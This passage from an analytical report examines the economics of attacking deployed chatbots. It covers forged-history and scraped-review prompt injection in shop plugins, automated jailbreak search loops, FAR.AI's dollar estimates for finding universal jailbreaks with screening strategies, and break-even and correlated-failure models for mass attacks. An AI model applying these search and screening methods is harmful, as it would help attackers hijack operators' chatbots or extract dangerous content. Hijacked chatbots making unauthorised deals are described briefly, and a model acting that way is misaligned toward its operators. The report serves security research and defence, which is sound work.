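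Appended text sometimes worked better against more capable models. The attack succeeded in 70% to 100% of runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but never on GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suspect that the stronger models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains. An operator also cannot judge this risk from how well a model resists its users. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 37 model variants and found that reliably following the system prompt over the user did not predict resistance to instructions in tool outputs.

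### Repairs and the vendors' responses

Plugins can block forged histories with ordinary web security. A plugin can keep the conversation on a server, or it can digitally sign every genuine message and reject any unsigned message. The signing key stays on the server, so a visitor cannot produce a valid signature. In tests by Giovanny and colleagues, an integrity check on stored history detected all 126 alterations on each of three model families and raised no false alarms.

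Such a check shows only that nobody has changed the record, so it can't detect an attack in the visitor's newest message or in a review that the scraper collected as intended. Giovanny and colleagues also tested filters for hostile instructions. The filters stopped every instruction with recognisable markers, but reworded instructions succeeded 47.7% to 49.5% of the time, about as often as with no filter.

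For the remaining risks, Kaya and colleagues built two prototype defences that plugin developers could add cheaply. One, UGCBuster, looks for the parts of a web page that hold text from users, so that the operator can exclude them from scraping. It groups text by its place in the page structure and has a language model look for signs such as usernames, timestamps and question threads. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

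Their other prototype has a language model rewrite a tool's instructions to include explicit rules against hijacking, such as one limiting notifications to a preset channel. When the team repeated its experiments, attack success fell by 40% to 75%. The symposium's reviewers noted that it is unclear how well either defence would withstand strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Even with a reduction of that size, a mass attacker would still succeed many times if delivery costs almost nothing.

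In October 2024, the researchers reported the history flaw to all eight vendors, and four replied within three days. By December, the vendor of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its own servers and introduced stricter prompt templates. This change protected thousands of deployments because the conversations on all its customers' websites pass through those servers. The second most popular plugin remained open to forgery because some of its customers' workflows depend on changing messages, but it now logs a warning when it detects a change. The other six vendors had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared.

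The researchers counted about 3,800 sites using the seven unrepaired plugins in August 2024 and about 5,700 in April 2025. This growth offset nearly half of the reduction in exposure from the repair. The researchers also told the vendors of the two most popular plugins about the scraping flaw, but neither acted.

### Exposure and actual abuse

The study measured how many websites were exposed and how well attacks worked in a simulation. It does not show that anyone has exploited these chatbots on a large scale. The simulated success rates could be too high, because the researchers used the best of five wordings for each goal, or too low, because they did not try the most advanced attack methods. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

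An earlier poster from the same project, *Wild Chatbots* by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, raised the possibility of combining vulnerable chatbots into a network that performs arbitrary tasks at their owners' expense. People already take free computing from AI services. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to 64 AI services into general-purpose programming interfaces. One of the services was the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, which had become a back end for coding software. Most of the activity involved general chatbots such as DeepSeek and Gemini and mostly worked by imitating the requests that the chatbots' own websites send, so the figures show a motive for hijacking shop chatbots but don't count prompt attacks.

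Attackers exploit ordinary plugin flaws in bulk. TechRadar's *WordPress users beware* reports that the security company Wordfence blocked almost 30,000 attempts to take over websites through a flaw in a form-building plugin, most of them from two IP addresses. But the number of installations can overstate the number of victims. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) describes a flaw in a chatbot plugin with over 100,000 installations, but the flaw was critical only where the owner had turned on an option that is off by default.

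The form-building flaw gave attackers control of a whole website, which is much more useful to them than a shop chatbot that can only produce text. That difference shrinks as operators connect their chatbots to other systems. The most popular plugin in the study by Kaya and colleagues introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers found 144 chatbots with them switched on. Forty-two of these used tools their operators had defined, for purposes such as looking up orders.

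## Automating the search for a manipulation that keeps working

Kaya and colleagues tried five wordings for each of their goals and kept the best. Software can try thousands without anyone having to read the answers. Security teams call this automated red-teaming and use it to find weaknesses before attackers do, but attackers can run the same kind of program.

### The search loop

In an automated search, a proposer writes a candidate text, the target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. If the search is iterative, the proposer uses the scores to drop texts that failed and vary those that came close to succeeding. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) describes a search that stops at the first success or after a fixed number of queries.

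A proposer needs very little compute if it only recombines stored pieces of text, and more if it is itself a language model. It can fail by staying too close to the original request, which Menon and Cheng suspect is why many of the rewritten prompts in their tests triggered refusals. The target's provider charges per token, and each query gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. The judge is usually another language model, which adds at least one call per answer, and its mistakes can misdirect the whole search.

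The older methods differ mainly in how they produce the next candidate. Suffix optimisation, known since 2023, adds a string of tokens to a request and adjusts that string using calculations on the weights of an open model. Prompt optimisation has one model rewrite a request in response to another model's answers. Prompt transformation changes the framing or language of a request once, without feedback. Random sampling draws many candidates and keeps the best. New methods can be added to such a search quickly. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), coding agents turned published attack papers into working test programs in 28 minutes on average.

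### Models as attackers

Attacks run with the help of language models often succeed against small open models. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested seven attack programs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 120 harmful requests. Most of the programs use language models to plan the conversation or judge the answers, and some also use one to write the attacker's messages. Each program succeeded on between 45% and 98% of the requests, and the average was 75%.

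Leading commercial models resist better, but most are still more vulnerable to persistent attackers. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 models in *Proprietary problems*. Single-message attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.19% of cases and on GPT-5.4 in 2.74%. With iterative attacks over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points, while all three Amazon Nova models broke less often in longer conversations. A model's single-message result is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists a persistent attacker.

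More rounds do not guarantee more successes. Menon and Cheng gave an attacking model 20 rounds to rewrite each of 100 requests against three older open models, and it succeeded on 17%, 31% and 60% of the requests. A single transformation without feedback succeeded on 16%, 25% and 61%. The two methods rewrite requests differently, and each ran only once per request, but the comparison suggests that a good first wording can work as well as many rounds of feedback.

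### Judges that count the wrong answers

The lenient judges that inflated transfer rates in the study by Angell and colleagues can also mislead a search. If a judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, the proposer will keep producing texts that get harmless answers.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models with a stricter procedure. Three automated judges, all using GPT-5.4 mini, score each answer from 0 to 1. One rates how fully the answer complies, another whether it addresses the attacker's request, and the third how much of a prepared checklist of harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

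The team then labelled 600 answers by hand and relabelled the cases where people and judges had disagreed. The judges had wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real successes. When real successes are rare, false ones can outnumber them even at these error rates. If 10 of 1,000 attempts truly succeeded, the judges would find about eight of them and wrongly accept about 23 of the other 990, so roughly three-quarters of the reported successes would be false. A search therefore has to retest its apparent successes before it builds on them.

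The labellers were experienced in attacking models but were not chemists or biologists. They checked whether an answer gave specific instructions that looked usable, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy when jailbroken, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

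### Retries

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* attempts fail. If *p*, the chance of success per attempt, is 1%, the probability of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

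Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests are harder to get through than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half never work. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts each, only about 43% of the requests will have succeeded.

Miah and colleagues' results show this effect. In a test with single-message attacks, an automated attacker broke the unprotected Llama model on 67.5% of the 120 requests within three attempts. If every attempt on every request had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 31%, and ten attempts would succeed on 97.6% of the requests, leaving about three unbroken. The attacker actually succeeded on 90.8% within ten attempts, leaving eleven.

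Repeating a plain request helps even less. Timm and colleagues asked four commercial models 360 harmful questions, ten times each, without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Refusals that come from training or a filter, rather than from chance, are likely to recur.

The odds of success can also change between attempts. A proposer that learns from refusals improves its candidates, and a provider that notices the attack may block the account or change its filters. An estimate from the first few attempts can therefore be too high or too low.

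### What one success costs

Attack success rates give the same credit to an attack that works at once and to one that needs hundreds of queries. Menon and Cheng propose a score that distinguishes them. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (*K*/*N*)²

where *K* is the number of additional queries and *N* the maximum allowed. An attack that works at once scores 1, and one that uses the full allowance scores 0.8. The weight of 0.2 is a choice, so the score ranks attacks by an agreed penalty and does not measure what anyone paid. In their experiment, the 20-round method lost exactly a fifth of its score on all three models, because the program always used all 20 rounds. The results therefore say nothing about how early its successes came.

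Cost per success is easier to interpret. Miah and colleagues define it as the average effort per request divided by the attack success rate. The average includes failed requests, because an attacker spends effort on them before giving up. A defence's cost ratio is the cost per success on the defended model divided by the cost per success on the same model without the defence.

The paper's own defence, TRACE, trains a model to look for signs of manipulation in the conversation before it answers. In the single-message test, the attacker averaged 3.5 attempts per request on the unprotected Llama model and succeeded on 90.8% of requests within ten attempts, or about 3.9 attempts per success. With TRACE, it averaged 8.0 attempts per request and succeeded on 38.3%, or about 21 attempts per success, which is about 5.4 times as many.

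Across the seven multi-turn attack programs, the ratio for TRACE ranged from 3.1 to 122. The highest figure rests on two successes in 120 requests, and a third success would have lowered it to about 81. A defence can also have a high ratio against one attack and a low one against another. One of the rival defences multiplied the effort per success by 31 for one program and by only 1.1 for another. Attackers can choose their method, so the lowest ratio matters more to them than the highest. Effort is counted in different units for different programs, such as turns or whole attempts, and none of the ratios measure what a success costs in money.

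### From a single success to a reusable attack

A search that stops at its first success finds a text that has worked only once, on one request. Davies points out that some harmful projects take many interactions with a model. An attacker who plans to send a text to thousands of deployments also needs to know how often it will work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its tests, contrasts a "lucky one-off" with a "reusable key".

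Distinguishing a text that works reliably from one that works less often takes many more queries than finding the first success. Suppose an attacker wants a text that works on at least 75% of the requests in some domain. Eight successes in ten tries wouldn't establish this, because a text that works only 60% of the time does at least that well in one case out of six. Timm and colleagues calculate that the attacker needs 103 tests to separate a text that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker text and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one.

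Running 103 tests on every candidate would waste most of the money on texts that rarely work. A short screen removes these cheaply. If a candidate must succeed on at least four of eight requests to advance, one with a true success rate of 10% passes about 0.5% of the time, while one with a rate of 85% passes 99.7% of the time.

### How the AI Security Leaderboard tested four models

FAR.AI published the leaderboard in July 2026. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. They tested five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each has 72 requests, half technically specific and half openly harmful in intent.

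The attacks combined pieces from a collection of 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team drew 1,000 at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. The team first tested all 1,500 on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72.

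The scores determined which attacks were tested further, but the program did not use them to write better ones. Timm and colleagues left out iterative attacks because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks added 385 and 231, bringing the totals to the 448 and 249 reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI's press release. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks in every domain. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so someone with that experience would hardly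 need to search for one.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

To turn these results into dollars, Timm and colleagues modelled two attackers who take candidates in random order and stop at the first one they can confirm as universal. The screening attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full 103 tests only on those that work on at least half. The blind attacker runs all 103 tests on every candidate. The expected cost is the product of

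- the price of one query,
- the average number of queries per candidate,
- the average number of candidates needed to find a universal one,
- and a correction for near-duplicates.

The correction raises the cost when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

This example assumes that a query costs two cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, one in 100 is universal, and none are duplicates. The screening attacker uses 17.5 queries per candidate on average and pays $35 for a universal jailbreak, while the blind attacker uses 103 and pays $206. The table gives the estimates for the two weaker models.

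| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in all five domains and for both attackers. FAR.AI's announcement and press release give lower figures for the other two models, $58 for Grok ($24 in the cyber domain alone) and $278 for Gemini. These figures are the average amount spent on random search per universal jailbreak found. They are the basis for the claim that the most expensive model to jailbreak costs more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

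The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. The $14,200 is a lower bound, which the team calculated because the search had no successes. If a search through 1,000 random attacks finds nothing universal, it is 95% likely that fewer than about three in 1,000 are universal, and the bound is the cost of a search at that rate. However, when almost nothing passes the screen, the screening attacker uses eight queries per candidate and the blind attacker uses 103. The published formula should then give the screening attacker a bound about 13 times lower, yet both attackers have the same bound. The blind attacker's figures allow a more cautious comparison. Outside biology, they show that a search against either of the two strongest models costs at least 15 to 20 times as much as one against Grok.

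Timm and colleagues also varied their assumptions one at a time, and the order of the models never changed. When they changed only the length or strictness of the screen, Grok's median cost across the domains stayed between $120 and $323, provided the attacker screened at all. The number of confirming tests mattered more. As it increased from 21 to 441, the cost rose roughly in proportion.

Biology is the exception for the weaker models. The search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably partly because of a filter in front of the model. Their providers rejected 81% to 100% of the plain biological requests before the model produced any answer, but few or none in most other domains. The judges may also have contributed, because they missed a third of the real successes in biology. A jailbreak that worked on every request could therefore score about 67%,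 which is below the threshold. Passing was still possible, since the same procedure had found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

### What the prices leave out

The estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building it, so they are too low for an attacker who starts from nothing. They also cover only the queries, not the risk of losing accounts. They may be too high for a skilled attacker, since they describe random search.

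They are also a poor guide to how well a model resists attackers who adapt to its answers. The leaderboard's attacks produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5, whereas AISI found one for malicious cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI changed the model's safeguards after AISI's test, so the two results may not describe the same system. But both could be true even if the safeguards had stayed the same, because a model can withstand 1,500 fixed attacks and still fail against people who learn from each refusal. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica.

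All the tests ran directly on the models, without a shop's system prompt or tools. Some of the 67 techniques alter the system prompt or invent earlier turns of the conversation. A paying customer of the model's provider can do both, but a website visitor can do so only if the chatbot software has a flaw like the one in the plugins. The prices therefore apply better to someone who wants forbidden knowledge than to someone who wants to hijack chatbots. The person seeking knowledge can use whichever model is cheapest to break, while the hijacker has to break the models that the targets use. Both pay for the search only once, no matter how many times the resulting text works.

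Prices of this kind also go out of date quickly. The security company F5 runs a separate index, and in August 2026 its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) likewise ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 High third.

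## How mass attack differs from a single misuse

An attacker pays only once to search for a prompt that works, so whether the attack makes money depends largely on the number of targets. A mass attacker can spread the expense over thousands of conversations, while someone who misuses one chatbot once has to recover all of it from a single conversation.

### The break-even point

The earlier formula for an attacker's gain becomes simpler if a single number, *p*, stands for the chance that the text works on a randomly chosen target. As before, *F* is the cost of the search, *c* the cost of reaching one target and *v* the average value of a success. The expected profit over *n* targets is

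*n* × (*p* × *v* − *c*) − *F*

If an average target brings in more than it costs to reach, the attacker breaks even at

*n* = *F* / (*p* × *v* − *c*)

In a hypothetical case, an attacker spends $5,000 searching for an attack prompt and five cents sending it to each target. The prompt works on 2% of targets and each success is worth $10, so the average target brings in 20 cents, or 15 cents after the cost of sending. The attacker breaks even at about 33,300 targets. If the model's developer blocks the prompt after 20,000 targets, the attacker has spent $6,000 and collected $4,000 from 400 successes, a loss of $2,000. With a million targets, the profit would have been $145,000. Attacking a single target once would be profitable on average only if a success were worth more than $250,000.

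The table changes one assumption of this case at a time.

| Change to the invented case | Left per target after delivery | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 cents | about 33,300 |
| Search costs $500 | 15 cents | about 3,300 |
| Success is worth $5 | 5 cents | 100,000 |
| Delivery costs 15 cents | 5 cents | 100,000 |
| Success is worth $2 | minus 1 cent | never |

A cheaper search lowers the break-even point in proportion, and FAR.AI's estimates of the search cost for the two weaker models on its leaderboard were mostly a few hundred dollars. However, if successes are worth too little or delivery costs too much, every additional target loses money. The outcome also depends on how quickly the attack is blocked, since a script that sends ten messages a second reaches 33,300 targets in under an hour.

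Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use almost the same formula for attacks on ordinary software: the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing the attack. They use it to explain why criminals concentrate on popular programs. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. By the same reasoning, attackers will search more for weaknesses in a widely used model or chatbot plugin than in a rare one, even if the popular one is harder to break.

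### Scalable and targeted attacks

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many with hardly any security precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by how attackers' costs grow. When the number of people attacked doubles, the cost of a scalable attack much less than doubles, while the cost of a targeted attack doubles because every victim takes effort. The invented prompt attack is scalable over the relevant range, since attacking 20,000 chatbots costs $6,000 and attacking 40,000 costs $7,000.

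Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, a targeted attacker with the same budget who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could reach 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 emails in the spam campaign. Personal messages work better, but not by enough to make up that difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for phishing emails written for them and 16% for generic ones, a 4.5-fold improvement. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who have far more to lose than average, and has to be able to recognise them. Most people are not worth the effort, so they never see most kinds of attack.

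Being a small target protects a shop's chatbot from attackers who would have to study it first, but not from a script that sends the same text to every chatbot it can find.

Language models may weaken Herley's distinction by doing the individual work cheaply. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between breadth and depth, and that models could give them both. In one test, they had models search about half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% were correct. The tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, but the extra expense paid off if each password was worth more than 40 cents.

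That comes to between one and two hundredths of a cent per email. On Herley's figures, tailoring the spam campaign would have paid only if it added less than a few thousandths of a cent per message, so even this would have been too expensive. In the invented chatbot case, the same 4.5-fold improvement would raise the success rate from 2% to 9% and bring in another 70 cents per target. Adapting an attack to a particular chatbot is a different task from reading an email, but automated tailoring could cost a thousand times as much and still pay.

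### Correlated losses

Herley's distinction is about how cost grows with the number of targets. In *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026) also consider how damage grows, counting how many users an attacker affects with each protection broken. They too doubt that personalised attacks remain unprofitable now that AI can write them. Where a single authority vouches for everyone's encryption keys, stealing that authority's key exposes all users. In one large network where users vouched for each other, 965 of the 39,796 participants (2.4%) directly trusted the best-connected key. A flaw in a widely used model resembles the theft of the authority's key, while a flaw in one shop's system prompt exposes only that shop.

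The average failure rate doesn't show how a mass attack differs from a single misuse. Suppose an attacker sends a new text to 1,000 chatbots, each with a 1% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is 10 whether or not the chatbots' weaknesses are related. If the weaknesses are unrelated, the actual number will probably be close to 10, but if all the chatbots have the same weakness, the text will break either all 1,000 or none.

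| | Unrelated weaknesses | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 20 or more fail | about 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) describes a similar all-or-nothing pattern when worms or botnets attack one target many times. If the target's defences stop one copy of an attack, they will typically stop the rest. The pattern also saves a mass attacker money. If the chatbots share a weakness, the attacker can test the text with a few trial messages and avoid paying to send it to the rest if it fails.

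Real groups of chatbots lie between the two extremes. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the failures of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated weaknesses to 1 for a fully shared one. The variance of the number of failures is then

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number typically differs from its average of ten. It is about 3 with unrelated weaknesses and 99 with a fully shared one. At a correlation of only 0.1 it is about 32, so even a group that isn't uniform can produce very large losses.

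Adding more chatbots does not reduce this risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in trading decisions. The researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value explained. The remainders were correlated between models, more strongly between more capable ones. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, about half that of a single model. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation, which suggests that a second supplier may add less diversity than its customers expect. However, the experiment used invented markets and no prompt attacks, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. In their simulations, similar behaviour was also beneficial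 as long as the models' information was accurate.

An operator with one chatbot faces a 1% chance of failure in both columns of the table and cannot find out which column applies by testing that chatbot. The difference shows after a failure. If the weakness is shared, the vendor's other customers all need help at once, and a replacement chatbot may fail in the same way. A company that runs all 1,000 chatbots is exposed to the whole range of outcomes, so it has reason to keep a way of serving customers that does not depend on the same model, even if the chatbots' average record is good.

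The two columns represent different risks for an insurer. Suppose one such attack comes each year, every failure costs $10,000, and the insurer covers all 1,000 operators. Expected claims are $100,000 a year either way. With unrelated weaknesses, claims reach $200,000 about once in 300 years, so premiums somewhat above the average and a modest reserve are enough. With a shared weakness, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1% chance each year of facing $10 million in claims, so even decades of profit would not show that its premiums were adequate.

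Insurers worry about failures that hit many companies at once. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across many industries and countries, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure hits many clients, the Marketing AI Institute reports. Such exclusions leave operators uninsured for the shared failures they can do least about. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens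 to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the law that covers nuclear accidents.

These warnings cover AI failures of every kind and address the possible size of a loss more than its likelihood. A report by the AI insurance company AIUC put the direct losses from a severe event at around $100 billion, but Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Kalinich co-wrote the AIUC report, so it does not independently confirm his warning.

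### Chatbots and human staff

A story that fools one cashier may not fool the next. In the Schneier on Security essay about the drive-through worker, Schneier and Raghavan describe several layers of human defence. People have instincts about what is normal, they learn whom to trust through repeated dealings, and their employers train them in procedures and approvals. They also have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. A worker who is unsure can ask the boss, but a model will usually decide without asking.

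The essay is about individual judgement, but the same qualities also make it harder to attack many people at once. Cashiers at 1,000 restaurants differ in experience and temperament, so few stories will work on all of them. Those who see through the story can warn their colleagues, which lowers the success rate while the attack is still going on. The instances of a chatbot do not normally learn from each other's conversations, so the thousandth is as easy to fool as the first until somebody notices the attack and changes the system.

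People also take longer to deceive. At the minimum wage in Herley's example, an hour spent on each cashier would cost the caller about $7.25. If each success were worth $10, as in the invented case, the caller would lose money even if half the cashiers gave in. Much of the chatbots' greater exposure comes from this difference in delivery cost, so that part would remain even if each chatbot were as hard to fool as a person.

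The comparison has limits, because frauds on people scale as well. Schneier and Raghavan recall a scammer in the 1990s and 2000s who phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. People share weaknesses such as deference to authority, so one script can work in many places. When messages cost almost nothing to send, a fraud can succeed even if very few people fall for it. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates that if one person in a million believes an offer of easy money from a Nigerian prince, there are 2,000 victims among two billion internet users. The 16% of people who fell for generic phishing emails is also a larger share than the 2% of chatbots in the invented case.

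Criminals now use AI to write such messages for human victims, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that systematic data on how often this happens are limited. Chatbots have one advantage over people here, because a developer can correct every copy of a model in one step. Nobody can retrain two billion people that way, and people still fall for the "Nigerian prince" scam decades after the first warnings.

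### Harms that add up and harms that need one success

The harm from fraud and data theft grows with every target, and the break-even formula describes harm of this kind. Other harms need only one success, since a weapon recipe is worth no more from a second chatbot than from the first. If having it is worth *V*, the expected profit from trying *n* chatbots with unrelated weaknesses is

*V* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) − *n* × *c* − *F*

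The term in the outer brackets is the chance of at least one success, which cannot exceed 1. With a 2% chance per chatbot, it reaches 87% after 100 chatbots and 99% after 228. Further targets barely raise this chance, but they keep adding successes. A fraudster could expect four or five successes from 228 targets and about 400 from 20,000.

Diversity among chatbots reduces one of these harms and increases the other. In the table of 1,000 chatbots, unrelated weaknesses prevent a mass failure but make it almost certain that at least one chatbot fails, and someone seeking a recipe needs only one. If all the chatbots share one weakness, that person gets nothing 99 times out of 100. An operator or regulator who encourages a variety of models to limit mass fraud therefore does nothing to keep dangerous information out of reach, because people can get it from the least protected model.

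A defence against a mass attack can start late and still prevent most of the damage. If a fraud could have reached a million chatbots and a block stops it after 20,000, the block has prevented 98% of the damage. A single request for a weapon recipe has to be blocked before the chatbot answers it, which helps explain why developers try to prevent such answers from the start. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

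Many real cases fall between mass attack and single misuse. Davies points out that a long weapons project may need answers to many questions. A published jailbreak can give the same instructions to a thousand people, and the danger may grow with their number even though each of them needs only one success. The damage from stolen customer records grows with the number taken, but one leak is enough to expose a trade secret. Herley observes that for an intruder who wants only recognition, not money, "once he's in he's done", and a few screenshots may be enough.

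Scale matters far more for fraud and data theft than for dangerous information. The number of chatbots that one text can break is a good guide to how much damage a fraudster could do, but not to whether a determined person can get one forbidden answer.

### Why a mass attack may not pay

A high success rate can still produce little income. Herley (2016) argues that turning access into money is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs money mules, people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and because mules are scarce, stealing more passwords mainly lowers their price. In the break-even formula, *v* is constant however many targets the attacker reaches, but for many stolen goods it will fall as that number grows. Even the botnet that sent a third of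 the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, likewise find that misleading one more automated trading agent costs an attacker nothing extra, but that a single forced trade is worth little and profiting from many takes capital.

Victims can also undo some successes. In a case Securelist describes, a dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a car for one dollar, but the chatbot could not hand over the car itself, and the dealership refused the deal. If the same trick had worked on chatbots at 1,000 dealerships and all of them had refused, the attacker would still have gotten no cars.

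Operators can sometimes be held responsible for what their chatbots say. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website. The Decoder describes the outcome as an order to honour a discount that the chatbot had invented. The passenger had not manipulated the chatbot, so the case does not show that a court would enforce a deal obtained that way. The operator is in a much weaker position when the chatbot acts directly, for example by issuing a refund or sending a file, and nobody checks the action first. The operator may be able to recover a payment, but it cannot recover data that someone has already copied.

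Reversing a successful attack also takes staff time. If each of the 400 successes in the invented case took ten minutes to undo, the operators would together lose about 67 hours of work, even if they kept all their money. An unprofitable attack can therefore still do damage, and the break-even point does not deter someone who wants disruption rather than profit, or who misjudges the numbers.

Differences between deployments are another obstacle. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. This may get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attacker who had to learn the tools and rules of every shop's chatbot would have the same problem. Herley notes that some operating systems deliberately create such differences by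 arranging a program's memory differently on each computer. He also suggests that even a small charge per message could stop a scalable attack, and in the invented case 15 cents would remove the whole margin.

An attacker may need several texts if one does not work on every target. Systemic adversarial robustness measures how many distinct attacks are needed against a group of models, and the attacker has to pay to find each one. In the hypothetical case, three texts at $5,000 each would raise the break-even point from 33,300 targets to 100,000, unless the search for one text helps to find the next.

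Extra defences have a similar effect. In Lohn's model, an attack must get past every defence, so the chances of getting past each one multiply. Even a filter that misses 43% of attacks, a failure rate from one of Lohn's examples, would lower the success rate in the invented case from 2% to 0.86% and raise the break-even point to about 139,000 targets. With another such filter, the attacker would lose money on every target. This calculation assumes that the defences fail independently. The real reduction will be smaller if a disguise that gets past the model also gets past the filters, or if every operator buys the same filters and the attacker tunes the text against them.

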